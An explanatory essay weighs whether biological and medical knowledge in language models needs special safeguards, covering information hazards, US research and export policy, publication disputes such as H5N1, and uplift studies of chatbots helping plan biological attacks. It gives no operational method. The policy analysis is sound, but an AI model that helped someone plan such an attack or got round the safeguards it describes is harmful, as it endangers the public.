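# Whether dangerous medical and biosecurity knowledge in AI systems needs special protection

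## What counts as dangerous knowledge, and the controls it already has

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include much of published medicine and biology. A small part of that material could help someone poison a person or cause an outbreak. Societies already control dangerous information through secrecy and export law, oversight of research, editorial review, limits on instructional speech, and the terms of use of whatever service supplies it. These ordinary information controls apply whoever holds the information. AI companies have begun to add special handling, which acts on the AI system itself. They remove material from a model's training data, block some answers, check who is asking, or guard the model's files. People who work on biosecurity (the protection of dangerous biological material and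 information against theft and misuse) disagree about whether AI systems need special handling and, if so, for how much of biology and medicine.

A doctor at a poison centre needs to know how much of a toxic substance can kill an adult, and how soon symptoms begin, to decide whether a caller should go to hospital. A pharmacology student needs the same facts for an exam. A person in a suicidal crisis, or someone who plans to poison others, may ask for them in exactly the same words. A plain answer serves the doctor and the student but could contribute to a death in the other two cases. A flat refusal leaves the doctor searching elsewhere while a patient waits, and it doesn't give the person in crisis the support they need or a route to help.

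The sentence alone doesn't distinguish these four people. The rest of the conversation sometimes does, since a doctor will usually mention a patient, but such details are easy to claim and hard to check. Whether the fact is dangerous depends on who receives it, what that person wants, and what else they have.

### The terms

Knowledge, material or a tool is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a doctor can use the lethal dose of a drug to decide when to treat a patient, and a poisoner can use it to decide how much to give. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that biological AI models, which learn mainly from data such as gene and protein sequences, can also be dual-use, since a model able to design therapeutic antibodies could also help someone make a virus more harmful. Nearly all of toxicology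 and much of microbiology is dual-use in this sense, so the label is far too broad to justify restricting anything by itself.

The term "information hazard" comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper distinguishes several forms, three of which matter for biology. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop without further detail. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a particularly potent possibility, even one already in print, because this narrows a would-be attacker's search through a vast number of possible methods.

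Attention hazards complicate both the familiar reply that the information is "already public" and the case for restricting it. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He catalogued ways information can do harm but expressly declined to weigh those harms against the benefits of openness, so his paper provides terms for discussing the harms without settling what anyone should withhold.

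Dual-use research of concern is a much narrower, official category. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) give the established definition as life-sciences research that someone could turn "directly" into a serious danger, with "broad potential consequences", to public health or safety. The words "directly" and "broad" exclude most of medicine. A table of lethal doses, for example, is dual-use but falls outside the definition because it threatens only one or a few people at a time.

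Select agents are a still narrower category, the pathogens and toxins that the US government lists under the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory must register before it may hold one, and the government vets the people with access. The rules cover physical samples, so anyone may read about a select agent in a library. Pannu and colleagues think that such lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms but are poorly suited to AI, because modern biotechnology moves traits between organisms and a list cannot anticipate new combinations. They would judge an AI model by what it enables a user to do.

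### The ordinary controls

American science policy treats openness as the default. In the early 1980s officials feared that the Soviet bloc was building weapons with American technology, and some wanted tighter control of university research. A National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson found that technology was leaking, but that open scientific communication contributed little to the leak. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually cited as NSDD-189, called for the products of federally funded fundamental research to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research meant work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security required control, the government was to classify the research, and the funding agency had to consider classification before awarding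 the grant.

Under this arrangement, an agency has to anticipate the danger, either before the award or in a periodic review of running grants. If it does not classify the work, the researchers may publish it, and a language model might later learn it. The directive forbids further restriction "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary on the directive, recorded academics' relief but found a loophole for renewed control in this wording and in the accompanying memorandum.

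US export law, one of the statutes that remain, covers technical data as well as goods. It treats the release of controlled data to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export." University research mostly falls outside these rules. According to Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guidance page for its researchers, NSDD-189 was meant to keep both the conduct and the findings of fundamental research free of deemed-export restrictions. COGR, an association of American research universities, gave the same account in a 2001 handout, but noted that Congress had removed all satellites, including research satellites and related data, from the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. Export law can therefore apply to a company's unpublished process data, but it hardly affects journal articles or textbooks.

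Oversight of experiments begins before there is anything to publish. In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced the policies on dual-use research of concern that it had issued between 2012 and 2024. The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Work that only might produce such a result can still be funded after an independent body has reviewed it. Lead researchers must attest in writing to their own assessment of the work before they apply. If a funded project becomes prohibited research, they must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours. A violation can lead to the loss of eligibility for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

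The policy's list of serious consequences expressly includes an information hazard, so the government accepts that knowledge itself can be harmful. But the prohibition doesn't cover purely computational research, including developing models and using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The policy applies once somebody proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory.

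ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, adds that the government does not intend to impede the conduct or publication of basic or applied research. ASM, the professional society for microbiologists, objected that the policy's broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. Much of the policy's effect will depend on how they distinguish research that "could potentially" produce a listed outcome from research with a "substantial risk" of doing so.

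Journals are the next checkpoint, but a weak one. Under the 2026 policy, authors describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" reviewing manuscripts on potentially dangerous work more strictly than in ordinary peer review, though no law requires them to. An editor can ask for changes or reject a paper, but the authors can usually submit it to another journal or post it online themselves.

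American courts have rarely let the government block the publication of instructions for causing harm, and the best-known exception concerned nuclear weapons. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear-weapon design information from the moment it is created, whoever creates it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and the magazine ran the article. Biology has no equivalent statute, so a court would have a weaker legal basis for an injunction, and the *Progressive* case suggests that an injunction may achieve little once a second publisher has the material.

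Liability after the fact is easier to establish, at least where the publisher's intent is clear. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed, holding that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from a claim of aiding and abetting. The publisher had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. Similarly, a federal criminal statute punishes people who teach others to make a weapon of mass destruction if they intend a violent crime or know that the recipient intends one. Both rules depend on what the publisher or teacher intended or knew, so neither threatens the author of a toxicology textbook. It is unclear how they would apply to an answer that software composed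 for a stranger.

Terms of use are the most recent of these controls and the only one set by the AI company. Large providers forbid customers to use their models to develop biological or chemical weapons, and can close the account of anyone they catch trying. Because these terms rely on the user's promise to comply, they do little to stop someone whose breach goes undetected.

Unlike most of the rules above, medical controls restrict dangerous substances but leave information about them open. Dangerous drugs require a prescription, pharmacists keep registers of some of them, hospitals lock them up, and some countries cap the number of painkillers a shop may sell to one customer. Information about these drugs is in every medical library. The United States even requires the official labelling of a prescription drug to include a section on overdose where relevant, although a person in crisis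 might misuse it. The reasoning is that the clinicians, carers and patients who need the information vastly outnumber the people who would abuse it, and that drugs are easier to control than information.

There are exceptions for information about suicide. Journalists have guidelines against reporting details of method, and since 2006 it has been a crime in Australia to spread material online that promotes suicide or instructs people in it, though this offence also requires intent. Biosecurity also relies on controlling materials, through the select agent rules and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, but its practitioners have been more willing to debate controls on the information itself.

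### Three disputes over publication

Those arguments have mostly concerned single papers. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for pest mice reported that their modified mousepox virus had unexpectedly become far more lethal and killed even some vaccinated animals. Readers at once thought of smallpox, a related virus. The *Journal of Virology* had published the paper in full. In 2003 a group of journal editors said they might occasionally have to change or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefit. In 2004 a National Academies committee proposed seven classes of experiment for review in what became known as the Fink Report. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), a commentary by a virologist who welcomes the ban, traces most of the categories in the 2026 policy to that report.

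The fiercest dispute was over H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals normally used to model human flu. An American advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers paused such experiments. But experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay, partly because no one had a workable way to get the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The board reversed itself after seeing revised manuscripts, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by that summer.

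The affair led the US government to issue its first policy on dual-use research of concern while the dispute was still running. It also led the Dutch government to insist that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad. He complied under protest, a court upheld the requirement, and an appeal court later avoided deciding the principle. Export law can therefore apply to a scientific paper in a country that reads its exemption for basic research narrowly. The experiments were front-page news during the several months of delay, so in Bostrom's terms, the attempt to contain a data hazard had produced a large attention hazard.

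In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld the genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Other researchers later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, and the sequence became public. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which withholding went roughly as planned. The scientists withheld one item that they held themselves, for a stated reason that later evidence could remove.

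In all three disputes the idea became public immediately, and people argued only about the data. No publicly known attack has drawn on any of these papers, but such attacks are so rare that their absence is weak evidence for or against publication. The practical difficulty, which the World Health Organization's experts ran into, is that a journal can print a passage or leave it out but has no good way to show it to only some readers.

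### Where special handling can act

An AI company is in a different position, because it can intervene at several points between the published literature and the person who asks a question:

- In the training data, a developer can leave out hazardous documents or sequences before the model learns from them.
- In the model itself, further training can teach it to decline certain requests or can try to erase what it has learned.
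- Around the model, a classifier, which is a smaller AI system, can read requests and answers and flag those in a restricted category.
- In the choice of users, a provider can reserve fuller answers for people or institutions whose identity and purpose it has checked, a practice known as verified access.
- In the custody of the model's files, a developer can keep them under guard instead of releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

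The last choice limits the others. Hanke and colleagues point out that once a developer has released a model's files, it cannot recall them, add a safeguard to the copies or see how people use them. Users can also retrain an open model on the data its developer left out.

Developers of biological AI models have so far used few of these options. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 such models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse, and they found no legally binding requirement or standard framework for such safeguards. The European Union's AI Act governs general-purpose models that pose systemic risks but, as Pannu and colleagues note, excludes models used exclusively for scientific research. The American policy of July 2026, which appeared after both papers, did not fill this gap. It created an interagency group under the White House science office to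 monitor developments in computational biology.

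## The case that a language model makes knowledge more dangerous

Some people object to special handling on principle, before anyone has estimated the risk. They think only the use of knowledge can be good or bad, not the knowledge itself. If so, the law should punish poisoners rather than restrict chemistry, and an AI company has no more reason than a library to guard a fact. People who favour special handling usually reply that a language model is not a library. Whether that reply works depends on what it means to call knowledge neutral.

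### The neutrality thesis

Some defenders apply the thesis to knowledge and others to tools. In *The Medawar Lecture 1998 Is science dangerous?* (2005), the biologist Lewis Wolpert held that reliable scientific knowledge has no moral or ethical value and that scientists are not responsible for the technological applications of science. He explicitly contrasted science with technology and did not extend the point to technology.

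A language model is a technology, so the version about tools matters more here. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that people tend to assume this version rather than argue for it. One of Heyndels's examples is the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that GPS began as an aid to launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argued that technology is value-neutral in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in two premises. If a made object contained values in any interesting sense, we could find them by examining the object. We can't find them that way, so the values must belong to the people around it. Pitt's example is the blueprint of a road bridge, where he says a reader looking for values will find only numbers,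 such as the height of the span and the depth of the roadbed, with no principled way to call one a value and another a measurement. For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, strong enough to move that person to act, and a bridge doesn't endorse anything. He adds that a football stadium may mean prestige to a university's president and a career to a player, and asks whose values the building is supposed to contain.

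The conclusion has practical appeal because it leaves the blame with whoever does wrong, so teachers, librarians and toolmakers are not held responsible for what strangers do with their help. Heyndels mentions that it also appeals to developers because they can use it to evade responsibility for what their products do.

### Replies from design

Pitt chose a bridge because a well-known essay arguing the opposite view had used one. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) said that the planner Robert Moses had specified low overpasses on Long Island's parkways to keep buses, and with them poor and Black passengers, from reaching the beach. Historians have disputed the story, but Winner's argument doesn't depend on it. He also cites buildings and buses that shut out disabled people, mostly through neglect, and the mechanical tomato harvester in California. After the harvester arrived,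 the number of tomato growers there fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although nobody had plotted against small farms.

In each case the design had consequences even if nobody misused the technology, and someone who asks only about good and bad uses will miss them. Winner separates the decision to have a technology from later decisions about its features. He thinks people have the most freedom when they first introduce it, because investment and habit soon make the arrangement hard to change. For a language model, the decisions about features include who may use it, which questions it answers, and whether anyone can download it.

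Miller replies to Pitt that values can be present in an object without anyone noticing them. For example, bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, but most passers-by see only a bench. He proposes that an object embodies a value if it has physical features that some value-laden function requires and that have no other reasonable justification. Heyndels finds Miller's objections unconvincing but also concludes that artefacts can embody values. Heyndels argues that Pitt describes artefacts as if they were only bricks and measurements, when nobody can properly describe an artefact without mentioning what it is for. Once the description includes function and intention, an investigator can use ordinary empirical means to identify values, as well as harmful functions that no designer intended. Heyndels adds that the strong thesis, which holds that artefacts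 can never embody values, is so ambitious that one possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

The critics have the stronger argument here, but it doesn't establish much about language models. A bench with bars shows that some artefacts are not neutral, but not that a general-purpose chatbot is one of them. By Miller's own test, a model's ability to answer questions about toxicology would not count as embodying harm, because there is an obvious and respectable reason for it to have that ability. Showing that models make knowledge more dangerous therefore requires a different argument.

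### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Claiming that a true sentence is harmful in itself is different from claiming that a system which gives that sentence to anyone who asks changes what people can do.

The claim about sentences is hard to defend, and the literature on information hazards doesn't depend on it. By Bostrom's definition, a fact that reaches nobody carries no risk. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that how openly biological information should be shared depends partly on who might use it. Only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, but a single person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

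The claim that a language model's delivery makes knowledge more dangerous does not depend on the claim about sentences. It is about how many people attempt something harmful and how many succeed, so it could be true even if every sentence and every machine were morally neutral. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, argues similarly that guns may not kill people by themselves but make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way. The neutrality thesis even gives the claim about delivery some support, because someone who believes that only uses matter morally has good reason to care about a system that multiplies harmful uses.

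Guns also show why the size of such an effect is hard to guess. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that a gun turns whoever holds it into a potential gunman. Miller replies that he carried a rifle for about three years of non-combat military service and felt as if he were carrying a heavy broomstick. He also quotes Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and knew that he would eventually pull the trigger. Both accounts can be accurate, because a tool can greatly change how a few people act without affecting nearly everyone else. An average over all its users would barely reflect that change.

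The neutrality thesis can still settle who is to blame, since a poisoner who consulted a chatbot is responsible for the poisoning. But prevention is a separate matter, and a hospital can lock its drug cupboard without accusing anyone. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, a 2014 philosophy paper, argues for a presumption against what it calls Full Isolationism, the position that people deciding whether to create or spread knowledge may ignore how others will misuse it. One defence of that position is that knowledge is valuable in itself, apart from its consequences. This defence works better for a scientist who discovers something than for a chatbot that repeats a published method, because telling one more person adds nothing to the world's stock of knowledge.

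The claim that delivery by a language model makes knowledge more dangerous still needs evidence comparing the model with other sources. Lewis and colleagues count information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. If a would-be attacker could do just as well with a library and a search engine, the model adds no significant danger.

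### What a model does that a library does not

In 1986 Don Swanson connected medical research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers and toes lose their blood supply in the cold. The link between them was the thickness of the blood. Every fact he used was public, but no publication had joined the two subjects. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes this as an early success of machine-assisted discovery and concludes more generally that the published literature may already imply new hypotheses that have gone unnoticed because no human can read all the relevant papers.

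A language model can gather scattered facts in the same way for anyone who asks, and the method is not limited to fish oil. How much this matters depends on which facts are missing. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a single piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. A model that supplies nine easy pieces but not the tenth only saves an attacker some time searching the literature. Lewis and colleagues allow that the tenth piece might be a practical skill rather than a fact.

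The argument that repeating public information is harmless also weakens when the facts are gathered together. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a 2018 paper, describes a tragedy of the commons in which each link to an already public hazard seems nearly harmless, but together the links bring the dangerous details within everyone's reach. In 2018 this depended on many scientists each being slightly careless, but a model trained on the same literature can collect the details in one answer.

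A search engine works best for people who already know the right words, whereas a language model can fit its answer to the asker's situation and level of education. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, stresses that a model can also bring up things the user did not know to ask about. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist held a doctorate in virology, but one hypothesis is that he misunderstood something elementary about the agent he was working with. If so, he could hardly have searched for the correction, because he didn't know he was wrong. A model might have corrected him, but that might not have been enough, since Sandbrink acknowledges that the cult also failed for other reasons.

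Follow-up questions matter most once work has started and something has gone wrong. In another of its projects, the cult had relevant written protocols and still could not complete a laboratory step. This is the usual evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Sandbrink divides it into kinds that a model might affect differently:

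- Somatic knowledge is in the hands, such as the feel of a pipette. He expects AI assistants to leave it largely untouched.
- Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could put into words but rarely write down. A model that helps to find mistakes could supply some of these.
- Communal knowledge arises when people from several disciplines work together. A model that draws on all of those disciplines might replace part of the team.

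A model that could replace a team would also reduce the need to coordinate many people in secret. According to Sandbrink, the difficulty of doing so held back the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes and has probably hindered terrorist groups as well.

A model might also increase the number of attempts without making any of them more competent. Sandbrink suggests that if laboratory work looks easier with an assistant, more groups may try it, which raises the chance that one succeeds. Similar encouragement has happened before. Lewis and colleagues recount that Japan began its biological weapons programme after the Geneva protocols, in which other powers renounced such weapons, convinced it that the weapons must be useful. Al-Qaeda began its own programme after noticing how worried Americans were about bioterrorism. These cases are awkward for both sides of the debate, because the encouragement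 came from people trying to prevent harm. A model that refused one narrow topic with conspicuous alarm could have a similar effect.

Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative at the time. The best demonstration he could cite was an hour-long exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a hypothetical attack. It had no comparison group using only the internet, though researchers have since run controlled comparisons. But the features themselves are real, and anyone who has used a chatbot for a practical task such as repairing a boiler has encountered most of them.

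### One model for everyone

A popular language model replaces many people's separate judgements with one company's policy. An attacker who relies on people and books has to deal with many authors, librarians, teachers and suppliers, any of whom might become suspicious. Libraries also admit everyone, but no single institution decides what all readers may learn.

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a system grants each request only the access its task needs. A payroll clerk's login, for instance, opens the payroll but not the personnel files. Deployed language models almost never work like this. The large companies give every user a model with the same weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so a pupil who wants help with an essay uses a model that has learned as much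 microbiology as the one a virologist uses. Verified access can give those two people different answers, but it leaves the same knowledge in the model. So does training the model to refuse or filtering its output, and some prompts may still draw that knowledge out. The paper instead proposes limiting how much of the model's internal computation each request can reach.

They also argue that small risks add up, because more than a billion people use language models every day. If each of *n* users has the same small chance *p* of causing a disaster with a model's help in a given year, the expected number of disasters that year is *n* × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, if a billion users each had a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected number would be one disaster a year, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

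The sum is correct, but it is misleading to picture the risk as spread evenly over a billion people, nearly all of whom have no wish to hurt anyone. The risk depends on how many people would attempt mass harm, and that number doesn't rise just because more people use chatbots for their homework. The benefits also add up over the same billion users. A single policy does mean that an error in it recurs in every conversation, and that the company can correct it everywhere at once, which no library system has ever been able to do.

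To support their case, Rauba and colleagues write that access to such information was "highly safeguarded" before language models. They give no source, and the claim is mostly wrong for biology, as the American openness policy of 1985 and the full publication of the mousepox and H5N1 papers show. It is much more accurate for the design of nuclear weapons.

Rauba and colleagues then describe the safeguard more accurately as education, "possibly a PhD in chemistry", and concede that the information clearly exists elsewhere. Nearly anyone was free to read it, but few people could use it. A model that repeated secret information would be leaking it, and the remedy would be to restore the secrecy. But if the protection came from the difficulty of using the information, a model adds danger only to the extent that it reduces that difficulty. Rauba and colleagues assert that this barrier "is now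 vanishing". They open their paper with alarming lines from a 2024 exercise by Mouton and colleagues, in which researchers played would-be attackers, but that exercise found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a model and those of teams with only the internet.

Difficulty also hinders unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, scientists can share an easily discovered hazard widely, because such attackers probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publicising even an easy insight is risky, because many of them would never have worked it out alone. On this reasoning, a chatbot is dangerous mainly because it helps unskilled people, while a state weapons laboratory would gain little from having textbook biology explained to it.

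### The expected-harm argument

The case for special handling can rest on expected harm, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would cause, so an attack doesn't have to be likely. The numbers in the following example are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose unrestricted language models add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people. The expected harm is 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000, or 100 additional deaths a year. This is a long-run average. In almost every year there would be no additional deaths, and very rarely there would be 10 million.

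Restrictions can also lead to deaths by delaying research. King hopes that AI will speed up research on problems such as antimicrobial resistance and future pandemics, and a safeguard that obstructs this research delays its results. A treatment that would save 36,500 lives a year saves 100 a day. If special handling delayed one such treatment by one day each year, 100 people would die, as many as the handling could save in the example. It would save 100 only if it removed all of the added risk. If attackers could get half of the help elsewhere, it would save 50, and a delay of half a day would cancel that gain.

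A count of lives leaves out other harms, such as surveillance. Winner's essay discusses proposals to fuel reactors with plutonium, which terrorists might steal. He feared that guarding it would subject ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers to background checks, covert surveillance and wiretapping. Checking who asks a chatbot about microbiology and recording their questions is a much milder measure of the same kind.

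The larger problem is that nobody has measured the figure of 1 in 100,000. The table gives expected deaths per year under other assumptions, which are also invented.

| Added yearly chance | If the event kills 10,000 | If the event kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 1 |

The results differ by a factor of 10 million, and the historical record can't narrow that range much. If the true chance of the event were 1 in 1,000 a year, a century would still pass without it about 90% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the figure would be 99.9%. A century without the event is therefore likely under both assumptions, and language models have been in wide use for only a few years.

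Breaking the guess into parts makes it clearer but not much more reliable. Suppose that someone seriously attempts such an attack once a decade, that a model turns failure into success in 1 attempt in 100, and that 1 in 100 of those successes kills 10 million people. The chance of such a catastrophe is then 1 in 100,000 a year, which gives an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. If each of the three guesses is ten times too low, the expected harm is 100,000 deaths a year, and if each is ten times too high, it is one death every ten years.

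Lewis and colleagues think such uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has larger consequences than overestimating it. The arithmetic supports this view up to a point. If an official is 90% sure that models add no risk and gives a 10% chance to the figure of 1 in 1,000, the average is 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. That is ten times the original example, even though the official thinks the danger probably doesn't exist. But the whole result comes from the 10%, and anyone who can tell a frightening enough story can produce a number like that, which would justify restricting a great deal of biology.

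The same reasoning applies to the harm that restriction can do. In discussing the H5N1 experiments, Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors". Withholding the results might prevent someone from misusing the virus, but it would also hinder the people who watch for its natural spread. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 50 million people. If restriction added 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance that a natural outbreak killed 10 million people whom better-informed scientists would have saved, it would exactly cancel the benefit in the example. Even in the botulinum case, where withholding seemed to go well, Lewis and colleagues point out that keeping the sequence back severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment, and that other laboratories contradicted the original finding only after they had received the bacteria.

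Lewis and colleagues also conclude that this uncertainty makes information about the size of a hazard very valuable. Experiments can at least partly test whether a model helps people succeed where they would otherwise fail, though they cannot establish how often someone will attempt a massacre or how far an outbreak would spread.

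## The case that ordinary controls are enough

People who think ordinary controls are enough can accept that biology can be dangerous and that a model can gather scattered facts and answer follow-up questions. They can still expect this help to matter little compared with the obstacles facing an attacker who already has the information. Most of them would strengthen the controls that add to those obstacles and leave AI systems alone until someone shows that models make a large difference.

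### Only the added risk counts

Most of what a language model has learned about dangerous biology comes from published sources, so an attacker could have found it without the model. On this view, a model should be judged only by its marginal risk, which is the harm a person could do with it beyond what they could already do with the internet, libraries and other existing tools. If 2 in 1,000 attempts would succeed whether the attacker used a search engine or a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is zero. A transcript of a model explaining something dangerous is therefore weak evidence of marginal risk unless someone compares it with the results of an ordinary search.

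Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, applied this test to the research then available. Some of the group worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models, and others for universities and a technology-policy institute. They found only four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One was the small student exercise that Sandbrink had cited, and another was the exercise by Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, which had 45 participants. The third, by OpenAI, had 100 participants, half of them with biology doctorates, and like the RAND exercise found no statistically significant benefit from the model. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish the number of participants or make clear whether the result was statistically significant.

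Peppin and colleagues also objected to how little the developers had published about their methods, and noted that one contractor had been involved in all three studies that had a comparison group. They objected mainly that every study covered only information and planning. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, produce a working agent and release it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment linking better information to success at those steps.

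They found the evidence on biological AI models just as thin. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, had proved less useful than experimentally determined structures for some drug-design work. Good training data for such tools was also scarce and expensive. They concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk, but it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the risk from later ones. They also recommended paying more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose chatbots.

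The best reply is that these studies could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose that 5% of beginners complete a task with the internet alone and that a model doubles the figure to 10%. A study would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. OpenAI's study had 100 people in total. Both OpenAI's study and RAND's scored written plans instead of counting successes. This can reveal smaller differences, but people who write better plans are not necessarily better able to carry them out.

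The review is also old for this field, since the studies it covers tested models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This shows that the companies were uncertain, but it doesn't measure the marginal risk.

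Choosing a baseline is also difficult. If evaluators compare each new model with everything already available, including last year's models, every release may look acceptable while the total risk grows. Ten successive increases of 20% multiply a risk by about six. Evaluators could avoid this by comparing each model with a world that has no language models, but they would then be counting help that people can already get from an old model as risk added by the new one.

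### Skill, materials and organisation

Even perfect instructions might not be enough to build a biological weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She argues that the greatest barrier is specialised knowledge, because living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and handling, which makes them unpredictable.

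Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a Soviet attempt to move production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff still could not make the weapon, and production took five years to achieve. The gaps in knowledge closed only after scientists from the institute came to work beside their colleagues, and adapting the process to the local equipment, staff and conditions took three more years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original. The factory's staff were professionals with state funding and the designers' own instructions, far more than a chatbot could give a stranger.

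She attributes such failures to gaps in tacit knowledge. People may not realise that one of their habits is essential, and a team's shared knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. The way an organisation works can also help or hinder learning. In covert programmes, the secrecy that protects members from detection also keeps them from learning from one another. After an agent is produced, each later stage needs different skills and can ruin the work of the one before. Both the American and Soviet programmes at times faced contamination that they could not overcome.

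Aum Shinrikyo is the usual non-state example. The cult was rich, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about 20 people, so it did not lack determination, and poor organisation cannot fully explain its biological failures. Biological weapons seem to have been harder for it than chemical ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also cites Aum, with Iraq and the Soviet Union, as evidence that the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity can make a programme stop work and move its equipment. She would therefore expand export controls and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons.

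She doubts that AI removes these barriers. A beginner can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and must still adapt correct advice to a particular laboratory. The one randomised laboratory trial with beginners, published in February 2026, found no significant benefit from the models then available.

Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous biological capabilities, think this view understates the risk. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. If they are right, the history of state programmes sets too high a standard for judging what misuse requires. Governments wanted weapons that an army could produce in quantity, store and use predictably, whereas a terrorist might settle for much less.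 But their argument relies on expert judgement rather than an experiment, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case also relies on limited evidence from a small number of programmes, most of them decades old.

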